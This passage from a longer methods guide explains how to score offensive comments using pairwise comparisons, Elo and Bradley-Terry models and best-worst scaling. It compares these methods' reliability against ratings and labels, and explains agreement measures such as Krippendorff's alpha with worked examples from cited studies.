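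The model may also be wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that the model fits matches between about 200 chess programs poorly. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which most people find C worse than B, B worse than A, and A worse than C. The 90% in the example is therefore a prediction, and asking people to compare A and C would test it.

Despite these problems, the model is widely used. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes how social scientists use it to place texts on a scale, based on comparisons by people or language models. AI developers often train reward models with the same formula.

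### Elo ratings change after every answer

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means processing all the answers together. The Elo system, best known from chess, instead updates the ratings after each answer. Haak and Schaer start every text at 1500. Before each comparison, the system calculates the chance that the first text will win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_2 − R_1) / 400))

R_1 and R_2 are the two texts' ratings. After the answer, the first text's new rating is R_1 + k(S − E), where S is 1 if that text won and 0 if it lost. The constant k, which Haak and Schaer set to 32, limits how far one answer can move a rating. The second text's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

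Suppose the "genius" comment has a rating of 1600 and "Nobody asked you" has 1400. The formula gives "genius" a 76% chance of being picked. If an annotator picks it, it gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and the other comment loses the same amount, so the ratings become 1607.7 and 1392.3. If the annotator picks "Nobody asked you", the ratings change more because the result is more surprising. "Nobody asked you" gains 24.3 points and "genius" loses 24.3, giving 1424.3 and 1575.7.

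Elo's formula for E is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points, so the gap of 1.10 between B and A becomes 191 points. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, notes that an Elo update is a step towards the Bradley-Terry fit. The update moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the latest answer more probable, and moves them further when that answer was less expected.

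Because k doesn't shrink over time, Elo ratings keep fluctuating and depend partly on the order of the answers. This can be useful in chess, because players improve and recent games better reflect their current strength. A comment doesn't change, so there is no good reason to give later answers more influence. Narimanzadeh and colleagues reduce the problem by processing all the answers several times in random order. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, Bradley-Terry recovered the true order better than Elo in every setup. Elo's main advantage is that it provides current ratings during annotation, which can help a developer choose the next pair.

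### Counting the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, annotators pick the most and least offensive comments in a set. With four comments, these two choices order five of the six pairs, because the most offensive comment ranks above the other three and the middle two rank above the least offensive. In larger sets, the two choices order a smaller share of the pairs, seven of 10 for five comments and 17 of 45 for ten.

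Researchers could fit a Bradley-Terry model to these pairs, but they often just count. A comment's score is the share of judgements in which annotators picked it as most offensive, minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive. Suppose annotators judge a comment 48 times, and pick it as most offensive 24 times and least offensive 6 times:

24/48 − 6/48 = 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) report in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that this simple count gives results similar to those of more sophisticated statistical models.

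The count discards some information. A comment that annotators picked as most offensive 18 times and never as least offensive would also score 0.375. The count also ignores which other comments were in the set, so a comment grouped by chance with very mild ones will score too high. Hada and colleagues limited this effect in *Ruddit* by generating the sets at random and letting no two share more than two comments.

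### How many comparisons are necessary?

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 6,000 comments in *Ruddit* form about 18 million. Hada and colleagues used 12,000 sets of four comments and needed only 72,000 tasks. Collecting one judgement per pair would have taken 250 times as many tasks. Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid 20 cents per comparison in an experiment with Twitter conversations. At that price, judging every *Ruddit* pair once would cost about $3.6 million, although short comments might be cheaper.

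Two sets per item is a common ratio in best-worst scaling, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad recommend between 1.5 and 2. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) used 11,000 sets to score 5,500 sentence pairs for how closely their meanings were related, and asked only two people about each set.

Ordinary pairwise comparison doesn't need every pair either, because each answer provides indirect evidence about other pairs, as in the example of A, B and C. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of randomly chosen comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 would then require about 13 times as many comparisons, whereas the number of possible pairs grows about a hundredfold. They found this pattern in simulations and in a test where crowd workers compared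 41 Twitter conversations by how much the participants disagreed. The evidence for large datasets therefore comes from the simulations.

Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the work further. In their 2025 study of biased language, Haak and Schaer simulated 1,000 texts with known scores from 1 to 1,000. The simulated annotator made mistakes, especially on close pairs, and picked the right text 80% of the time when the scores differed by 90. Pairing texts with similar current ratings worked better than pairing them at random, probably because a comparison adds little information when its answer is almost certain.

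Haak and Schaer also tested ways to make fewer comparisons:

| Method | Cost | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, but after eight rounds the texts at both ends start to drop out | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| Three rounds of ranking lists of ten | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Lists take less work because ranking ten texts settles 45 pairs at once. Three rounds require 300 rankings, which settle 13,500 pairs, slightly more than the 12,000 in the first row. Haak and Schaer count a list of ten as the same amount of work as five pairs. That is a reasonable estimate for a language model, whose work depends largely on the amount of text, but it seems too low for people. Sorting ten texts by comparing two at a time takes about 22 comparisons. At that rate, the lists would take as much work as 6,600 comparisons, still only a little over half the work of the pairs.

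Haak and Schaer then tried the lists on real text, with language models as the only judges. On 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or not, GPT-5-mini's rankings matched 80.3% of the labels, compared with 78.0% when the same model labelled each sentence directly. On Reddit posts scored from supportive to discriminatory, both methods correlated at about 0.54 with the human scores. Lists took much less work than pairs, but were barely more accurate than asking the model to judge each text directly.

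### Comparisons can't show where "offensive" begins

Suppose a Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C scores of −1.1, 0 and 1.1. Adding 10 to each gives 8.9, 10 and 11.1, and every prediction stays the same. This holds for any number c, because the model uses only differences:

(s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j

Each possible answer has the same probability under both sets of scores, so no number of comparisons can show which set is right. Comparisons can establish an order and, if the model holds, distances, but not the score at which a comment becomes offensive. The three comments might all be harmless or all be vile. Narimanzadeh and colleagues value comparisons because annotators' thresholds don't affect the answers, but this also means the answers contain no information about those thresholds.

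Researchers choose the zero point for convenience. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, which the students considered the least serious offence on the list, though not necessarily harmless. Haak and Schaer set the average Bradley-Terry score to 0, while *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for AI judges, adds 1500 to put its scores on the Elo scale.

Best-worst scores range from −1 to 1. Each judgement adds one "most" and one "least", so if every comment gets the same number of judgements, the average score is always 0. A score of 0 therefore means that a comment is average for its collection, not that it lies on a natural boundary between offensive and inoffensive. The "genius" comment would score close to 1 among thank-you notes and close to −1 among death threats.

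A different kind of question can fix a zero point. In a 1952 lecture, *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described asking people whether they would rather receive birthday presents A and B together or present C alone. If the value of two presents is the sum of their separate values, adding the same number to every present's score raises the pair's total by twice as much as C's score. The predicted choice therefore depends on where zero is, so people's answers can be used to locate it. Applying this method to offensiveness would require assuming that two mild insults add up in the same way, which is doubtful. Even then, zero would mark the absence of any offence, whereas most people probably tolerate a little rudeness before they call a comment offensive.

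### Adding a cut-off

Some projects set the cut-offs from the distribution of scores. *Introspective X Training* (2026) used a language model to compare documents by how useful they would be for training, then divided the resulting Bradley-Terry scores into five levels at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles. The top level therefore always contains 15% of the documents, regardless of the collection's overall quality. A moderator using this method would label the same share of comments "very offensive" in a gardening forum as in a forum full of threats.

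Haak and Schaer counted a sentence as biased if its score was above the starting point or the average. This worked fairly well on the news sentences because the cut-off was near the middle, and their results imply that experts had labelled about 49% of the sentences as biased. If only 5% of a platform's comments were offensive, the same rule might flag nearly half of all the comments.

A better cut-off uses information from outside the comparisons. One option is to include *anchor* comments, whose status the developer has already decided. If a platform's policy team chooses a comment that only just breaks the rules, any comment with a higher score should break them too. Using several anchors is safer, since annotators may find one unusually harsh or mild.

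Another option is to let annotators give one answer about both items. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, listeners could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of choosing a recording. The equivalent answers for comments would be "both offensive" and "neither offensive", which would show whether the two comments fall above or below the annotator's threshold for offensiveness.

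Developers can also collect a few fixed labels. They might choose 200 comments from across the scale and ask people whether each one is offensive. If 30% say yes for comments that score around 0.1, and 60% for comments around 0.3, then half would say yes at about 0.23. They can then apply that cut-off to thousands of other comments without collecting labels for them.

Hada and colleagues left users of *Ruddit* to choose a cut-off, since the right one depends on the use. They read comments from five equal bands of the scale and found that those between −0.2 and 0.2 were mostly neutral and those above 0.2 were mostly offensive. This boundary also rests on a judgement made outside the comparisons, and readers with other thresholds might have put it elsewhere.

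## Are comparisons more reliable than labels and ratings?

Comparisons avoid the problem of annotators having different thresholds, but they take more work and need a separately chosen cut-off, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better scores. Researchers have no true offensiveness scores to check the results against, so they usually test *reliability*, meaning whether another group of annotators would produce similar scores. Comparisons have given more repeatable rankings than ratings in most direct tests, but few of those tests used offensive text, and much of the advantage can disappear once annotators' time is taken into account.

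### Ratings and best-worst scaling on the same words

Hada and colleagues chose best-worst scaling for *Ruddit* partly because of an experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad. American crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". Every term went through both formats:

- For the ratings, 20 workers placed each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4.
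- For best-worst scaling, workers picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms. There were 6,414 sets of four, and 10 workers judged each.

Both formats therefore used 64,140 answers. The researchers split each format's answers into two random halves, scored every term from each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Averaged over 100 splits, this split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Both figures are high, and a developer who can afford 20 ratings per item may not care about the difference. The gap was larger with five or fewer answers per term, which is closer to what most projects collect. It was also much larger for some kinds of phrase:

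| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with "can", "might" or similar | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Negative phrases with a negating word | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Positive phrases with a negating word, such as "not hurt" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

In the last row, two groups of raters put the same 83 phrases in almost unrelated orders. Part of the reason may be that the phrases are so similar that small inconsistencies are enough to reorder them. But best-worst scaling produced far more consistent orders for the same phrases, so their similarity can't be the whole explanation.

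Workers also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. They rated 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, and 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points. Differences were more frequent after longer intervals. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, point out that most language research assumes that an annotator's labels are stable over time, although human judgements rarely are. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report no such test for best-worst scaling, so this result shows a weakness of ratings but doesn't show whether comparisons share it.

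One limit of the experiment is that it tested judgements of sentiment rather than offensiveness. "Not hurt" means much the same to most readers, but the meaning of the "genius" comment depends on who says it to whom.

Best-worst scaling also required more reading than ratings for the same number of answers, because each answer covers four terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that it needed only 30% as many answers to reach a reliability of 0.95. In each half, it used three sets per term, while ratings used 10 answers per term. Since each set contains four terms, annotators saw each term 12 times with best-worst scaling and 10 times with ratings. If judging a set takes twice as long as giving a rating, best-worst scaling needs 40% less time overall, but if it takes four times as long, it needs 20% more. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort each format required.

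### Tests on offensive and hateful text

*Ruddit* shows that best-worst scaling can give repeatable scores for offensiveness. Its scores for 6,000 comments, based on judgements by 725 crowd workers in the United States, had a split-half reliability of 0.88 by Pearson correlation and 0.86 by rank correlation. But Hada and colleagues did not collect ratings of the same comments, so these figures don't show that ratings would have been less reliable. Reliability can also be high when annotators fall into opposed groups, because two random halves of the judgements will contain a similar mix from both groups.

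The difference between 0.88 and the 0.98 for sentiment doesn't mean much either. Each half of the *Ruddit* data had 24 judgements per comment, compared with 40 per term in the sentiment experiment, and the comments were longer and harder to judge. Reliability also depends on the mix of items. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, an analysis of 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments, found that people agreed least about moderately hateful ones. A dataset full of borderline comments will therefore look less reliable than one made up of clearly harmless and extremely hateful comments, even if the annotators are equally careful.

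Two formats can both be reliable and still disagree. In *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex*, Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella (2022) scored a lexicon of hate words with both 5-point ratings and best-worst scaling, then examined the words that received opposite scores. Reliability alone can't determine which score to believe for those words.

The most direct test on hate speech is in *Annotating Hate Speech* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2019). Crowd workers annotated 4,000 Italian tweets, selected with keywords related to immigrants, Muslims and Roma, in three ways. In the first, workers said whether a tweet contained hate speech. In the second, they rated it from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). In the third, they used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least hateful tweet in each set, and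 each tweet appeared in four sets.

Poletto and colleagues acknowledge that agreement figures for such different questions aren't comparable, so they used another test. They trained the same simple classifier on each version of the data and checked how well it predicted the answers for tweets it had not seen. To do this, they turned the ratings and best-worst scores into yes-or-no labels, trying several cut-offs. The table gives the classifier's *macro F1*. The F1 score for a category combines the share of tweets put in that category that belong there with the share of tweets belonging there that the classifier finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other tweets, and 1 would be perfect.

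| Format and cut-off | Tweets counted as hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label, majority vote | 635 | 0.627 |
| Rating, −0.5 | 1,014 | 0.585 |
| Rating, −1.0 | 409 | 0.594 |
| Rating, −1.5 | 145 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst, 0 | 1,782 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst, 0.25 | 1,020 | 0.635 |
| Best-worst, 0.5 | 508 | 0.601 |
| Best-worst, 0.75 | 153 | 0.518 |

Best-worst scaling has the highest score, 0.644, and Poletto and colleagues consider it slightly better than the other two formats. However, its cut-off classed nearly 45% of the tweets as hateful, compared with 16% under fixed labels. A looser cut-off gives the classifier more examples of hate to learn from, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the differences.

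Comparing rows with similar numbers of hateful tweets is fairer. With about 1,000 hateful tweets, best-worst scaling scores clearly higher than ratings, 0.635 to 0.585. With about 150, the two are nearly equal. Fixed labels, with 635 hateful tweets, score between the best-worst rows with 508 and 1,020. On this evidence, best-worst scaling has some advantage over this particular rating scale but none over yes-or-no labels.

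Even with better cut-offs, the test would show only how well the labels could be predicted from the words in the tweet, because each classifier had to predict labels from its own format. If workers had labelled every tweet with a swear word as hateful and ignored everything else, the classifier would have scored very well.

Best-worst scaling cost the most money and took the most time of the three formats. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in time more exactly in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*. Four trained linguists looked for bias in messages that employees had written to praise colleagues, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" They labelled the sentences by category of bias, then used best-worst scaling on 107 sentences that had raised some suspicion. Labelling a sentence took 25 seconds on average, and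 judging a set of four took 60. The whole job took each person about 45 minutes with labels and three and a half hours with best-worst scaling, because each set took longer and there were more sets than sentences.

If a set also takes 2.4 times as long as a rating, the 70% saving in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment falls to 28%. This is only a rough estimate, because choosing a category of bias is a different task from rating a word.

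Glenn and colleagues also found a simple substitute for best-worst scores: the share of the four linguists who had labelled a sentence as biased in any way. This share had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the best-worst scores. They conclude that labels can provide most of the benefit of best-worst scores if researchers keep every annotator's answer instead of taking a majority vote. The substitute is crude, because four annotators can produce only five different shares, so many sentences will tie. Still, the correlation suggests that the unmerged labels already contained some of the information credited to comparisons.

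Comparisons are also harder to use when the property is rare. In a larger collection of these messages, annotators saw bias in 452 of 4,224 sentences. At that rate, about 64% of random sets of four would contain no biased sentence, and the annotator would have to choose the "most biased" of four unbiased ones. A platform where few comments are offensive would waste effort in the same way unless it first selected comments likely to be offensive.

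### When simulated annotators disagree

In a simulation, researchers set the true scores, so they can check accuracy as well as reliability. Narimanzadeh and colleagues created 512 imaginary comments and 100 imaginary annotators. The annotators' perceptions varied around the true scores, and their thresholds for calling a comment toxic also varied. In one version, three annotators labelled each comment by majority vote. In the other, annotators compared random pairs of comments, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn the comparisons into scores.

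The results depended on why the annotators disagreed. When their thresholds varied widely, comparisons identified the toxic comments better than votes did. When their perceptions varied, the two methods did equally well for the same number of tasks. If sarcasm seems vicious to Ana and harmless to Chloe, they will disagree in either format. Comparisons did better when perceptions varied only if they outnumbered the votes. The same was true when some annotators answered at random.

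Letting annotators call two comments equal helped when the comments really were similar, because it moved their scores closer together. Accuracy fell when annotators called even very different comments equal.

Three choices in the simulation favoured comparisons or made the task easier than it would be in practice:

- A comment counted as toxic if its true score was above the average of all comments. Elo ratings also have a fixed average, so the comparison method had the right cut-off from the start. A real platform has to find one.
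- The rival method was a majority vote, usually among three people, which discards information. Giving it more votes narrowed the gap slightly. The simulation did not include averaged ratings.
- The truth was the average perception of the whole population. Narimanzadeh and colleagues say that other researchers dispute this, but consider the average a useful target for many applications. By this definition, a minority that sees something the majority misses is simply wrong.

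Their experiment with 41 Twitter conversations did not test whether comparisons are more reliable than votes, because nobody labelled the conversations individually and so there were no votes to compare with. The researchers calculated scores from all 1,640 answers, two for each possible pair, and treated those scores as correct. They then checked how closely smaller samples of the answers could reproduce them, which shows how many comparisons are needed to get close to the scores from the full set.

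### Matched tests on captions and paintings

Some newer studies have asked the same people to use both formats, though not on offensive text. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants judged how well captions described images. When they made comparisons instead of ratings, they worked faster and agreed more often with each other and with the reference answers. To test the formats fairly, the researchers turned each person's ratings into comparisons, leaving out any pair that the person had rated equally. This probably removed many of the hardest pairs and made the ratings look more consistent than they were. Comparisons still did better, although the study had only eight participants.

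Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 works: 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. Five experts judged each category. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from the same category on the same five properties.

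The comparisons gave more consistent rankings than the ratings. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same items and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Split-half reliability was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. This is partly because the experts used the rating scale differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. They differed this much even though all of them had studied reference paintings for each level beforehand and could look at them again while rating, so the paintings evidently didn't give them common thresholds.

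But the experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, and more data usually makes a ranking more stable. Zhao and colleagues therefore also checked agreement on single pairs. They worked out which painting each expert's ratings favoured and compared this with the expert's direct choice. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when their choices were inferred from ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.309 for ratings. Comparisons kept a modest advantage, but agreement was far from perfect in either format. When the same pair came up again, experts repeated their own answer between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert.

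The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7, so the experts could have rated every painting about 15 times in the time they spent comparing. Fewer comparisons might have been enough, because the researchers found with AI-generated answers that the ranking settled with far fewer pairs than they used. Even so, the study shows that comparisons were more reliable per expert, not per hour of work.

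Nobody compared a landscape with a figure painting, so the best landscape and the best figure painting could have the same score but differ greatly in quality.

Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to solve this problem. For each category and property, they chose up to six paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, and used them as anchors to place the comparison scores on the 1-to-5 scale. This made the scores depend less on the method of calculation. Scores from Elo and from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties differed by an average of 0.28 points without the anchors and 0.16 with them.

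### The longer document usually won

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could recognise deliberate differences in quality. For 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a contract, the researchers told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents of excellent, good and intermediate quality. On some tasks, the 51 lawyers in the study gave each document points for each item in a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria written by legal experts. On others, they chose the better of two documents.

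When comparing two documents, the lawyers chose the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. The rubrics did poorly partly because about three quarters of the individual criteria gave the same points to documents of different quality. A rubric with many criteria differs from a 1-to-5 rating of offensiveness, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how well such ratings would do.

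A simple preference for longer documents could also explain the lawyers' choices, because the document of higher intended quality was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To check, the researchers invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had seen before. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer. In these 300 judgements by 12 lawyers, the share choosing the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

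Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length with a simple model. Suppose the excellent document gains a fixed advantage Q from everything except length, gains L when it is longer, and loses L when it is shorter:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 0.266, so L is 0.133 and Q is 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage of 0.203 over chance. This estimate is rough, and the share left for everything else could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. A longer document may also contain more useful analysis, in which case some of the length effect is an effect of quality. But if the lawyers had judged only what the researchers meant by quality, adding words to the weaker document should not have turned a clear majority for the excellent one into a minority.

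### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Independent groups of annotators can make the same mistake, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad are too optimistic when they argue that similar scores from such groups should make us confident that the scores capture the true strength of a word's sentiment. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time. A shared preference for long documents would have raised that figure, just as a shared understanding of the law would.

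Annotators can take many shortcuts when judging offensiveness. Suppose they mostly look for swear words. They will rate an enthusiastic comment with a swear word in it as more offensive than the calm statement "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote". Any two random halves of the annotators will produce nearly the same ranking, so reliability will be excellent. Adding more annotators would raise it further without improving the ranking.

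Annotators' own opinions can have the same effect. In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, Wojatzki, Horsmann and colleagues (2018) collected 400 assertions about women and asked people how hateful each one was and whether they agreed with it. The two answers were strongly related, presumably because few people regard their own views as hateful. If most annotators share a prejudice, a dataset may consistently give low hatefulness scores to statements that express it. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't remove the problem, since the annotators would still favour those statements when comparing them with others.

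Narimanzadeh and colleagues examined this kind of error in another simulation. Half the items had a feature that should not have mattered, such as the race of the person in a profile picture, but the simulated annotators gave it some weight on average. Comparisons reflected this bias less than majority votes did, but did not eliminate it. The researchers say the bias needs attention at other stages of the process.

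Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the annotations, or deliberately changing one feature, as Yang and colleagues did with length. A developer could show the "genius" comment to one group of annotators under one profile picture and to a similar group under another. If the score changes, the annotators are judging the picture as well as the comment, and a split-half test within either group would not reveal this.

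## How is disagreement between annotators measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comments to which two annotators give the same answer. But if offensive comments are rare, two people who nearly always answer "not offensive" will nearly always agree, even if they have quite different ideas of what "offensive" means. Most researchers therefore report a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

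### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement. For two annotators using fixed labels, it is the share of comments they label differently. D_e is the expected disagreement, which is the chance that two answers differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the answers pooled across annotators and comments.

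Suppose Ana and Ben label ten comments. They both answer "offensive" for two, both answer "not offensive" for six, and split on the other two. Their raw agreement is 80%, so D_o is 0.2. The hat contains 6 "offensive" slips and 14 "not offensive" ones:

D_e = 2 × (6/20) × (14/19) = 0.442

alpha = 1 − 0.2/0.442 = 0.55

Now suppose they both answer "not offensive" for eight comments and split on the other two. Raw agreement is still 80%, but the hat contains only 2 "offensive" slips and 18 others. D_e falls to 0.189, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.189 = −0.06, slightly worse than chance. The table adds a case between these two, and an example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, in its last row:

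| Both "offensive" | Both "not offensive" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 60% | 0.095 |

High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence about a rare category. Ana and Ben never chose the same comment as offensive, and their alpha is −0.06, so nothing suggests that they share an idea of offensiveness. But a single comment can change alpha a lot here, since one that both find offensive would raise it to 0.41. A developer who wants to know whether annotators can recognise a rare kind of abuse needs enough examples of that abuse, however many harmless comments there are.

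Rarity matters in large datasets too. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports raw agreement above 97% on which tweets were scams and which contained adult content, but kappa was lower for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently. Rarity can lower alpha even when the number of disagreements stays the same. Suppose two annotators disagree on 20 of 1,000 comments, so they agree on 98%. If they use the two labels equally often, alpha is 0.96. If they agree that only 10 comments are offensive and 970 are inoffensive, alpha is 0.49.

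### Large and small disagreements

Two fixed labels either match or don't, but alpha can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. The ordinal version measures this distance by counting all the collected answers that fall between the two ratings, plus half of the answers that gave either rating.

In another example from Krippendorff, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Some answers are missing, which alpha allows, and 40 can be used: nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The distances are:

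4 versus 5: 2.5 + 1.5 = 4

1 versus 5: 4.5 + 13 + 10 + 5 + 1.5 = 34

Alpha squares these distances, giving 16 for a split between 4 and 5 and 1,156 for a split between 1 and 5, so the wider split counts about 72 times as much. The interval version assumes equal steps between ratings and squares the difference between the numbers, so the wider split counts 16 times as much. The nominal version, for unordered categories, counts both splits equally.

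For these 40 answers, alpha is 0.743 in the nominal version, 0.815 in the ordinal version and 0.849 in the interval version. The ordinal and interval values are higher because the observers mostly differed by one step, and these versions give small differences less weight than large ones.

Turning the same ratings into fixed labels changes alpha again, even though the observers' judgements stay the same. If a rating of 2 or more counts as "offensive", alpha is 0.72. It is 0.77 with a cut-off of 3, 0.85 with a cut-off of 4, and a perfect 1 with a cut-off of 5, because the observers never disagreed about which items deserved a 5.

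An alpha of 1 always means perfect agreement and 0 always means chance, and Krippendorff presents it as an advantage that researchers can judge many kinds of data by the same standard. But an alpha of 0.7 for ratings and 0.6 for labels doesn't show that the ratings are more reliable, because alpha also depends on the number of possible answers and how often people use each one. In *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, agreement after correction for chance was 75% on whether a comment was offensive and 47% on how offensive it was. The annotators may have been equally careful both times but had more ways to differ the second time. To compare formats fairly, researchers first have to convert the answers into a common form, as Zhao and colleagues did when they turned experts' ratings of paintings into choices between pairs.

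### Why researchers split comparison data in half

Annotators who compare two equally offensive comments should split about evenly. This split is useful because it gives the comments similar scores, but it lowers alpha. This is why Hada and colleagues used split-half reliability for *Ruddit* instead of an ordinary agreement measure. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which used best-worst scaling to score words for anger, fear, joy and sadness, gives the same reason. Researchers can still calculate alpha for comparisons, but a low figure may only mean that many items were close.

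Each half contains only half of the answers, so the correlation between the halves understates the reliability of the full scores. *Word Affect Intensities* therefore describes its figure of 0.91 as a lower bound. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction, estimates the reliability of the full data as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. It raises 0.91 to about 0.95, and *Ruddit*'s 0.88 to about 0.94.

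Even a very high correlation between random halves of the annotators doesn't show that individual annotators agree with each other. Suppose 200 annotators rank the same comments by offensiveness. A group of 120 ranks comments with swearing as the most offensive and sarcastic ones as the least, and the other 80 rank the comments in exactly the opposite order. A random half will contain about 60 people from the larger group and 40 from the smaller. In more than 99% of random splits, the larger group has a majority in both halves, so both halves produce the same ranking and the correlation between them is 1.

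But two people chosen at random from the 200 would have the same ranking only 52% of the time and opposite rankings the other 48%, so the average correlation between individuals is about 0.04. The final scores are highly reliable, but they reverse the ranking that 80 of the 200 people hold.

A narrow range of scores is one hint of the problem. With best-worst scaling, even the comment that the larger camp considers worst would score only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so all the scores would lie between −0.2 and 0.2. But very similar comments could also produce a narrow range.

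Individual differences can disappear in the same way without two opposed camps. If the average correlation between two people is r, the reliability of an average over n people is approximately:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between two people's ratings is 0.2, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 48 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.92. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, where groups of about 48 people rated abstract paintings. The correlation between two people was around 0.2, but the reliability of the average ratings was 0.92. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same criticism of Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's), because it rises as researchers add raters.

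*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) reports how 757 Americans rated the beauty of photographs. Scores from random halves of the group had an average correlation of 0.976, while the average correlation between individuals was only 0.40. The high correlation between halves therefore doesn't mean that people find the same things beautiful.

### What lies behind a split of three to two

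Researchers have to look at the comments to find out why annotators disagreed, because an agreement score doesn't show the reasons. *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025) provides new labels for 1,983 Wikipedia comments and keeps every annotator's answer. The annotators were master's students in data science, mostly from Eastern Europe and aged 19 to 26. They labelled each comment as an insult, incitement to hatred or violence, or neither, and the first two labels counted as offensive. Most comments had five annotators.

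Pachinger and colleagues found an alpha of 0.57 for whether a comment was offensive. This is below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, but that minimum comes from research where annotators apply a shared standard, and Pachinger and colleagues were collecting opinions. They point to two earlier datasets with alphas of 0.51 and 0.45. Professional experience doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a kappa of 0.46 between two expert content moderators.

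The students agreed far less about which words were vulgar, with an alpha of 0.05. The instructions defined vulgarity broadly, as any language unsuitable for civilised discussion, so the students could disagree about whether words such as "dumb" counted.

The researchers then examined 60 comments that three annotators had called offensive and two had not. One comment could have several of these features:

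| Feature | Comments |
|---|---|
| Open to opinion whether it is an insult | 41 |
| Attack on something other than a person | 12 |
| Clearly offensive | 7 |
| Open to opinion whether it incites hatred or violence | 5 |
| Offensive words in a quotation | 5 |
| Clearly not offensive | 4 |
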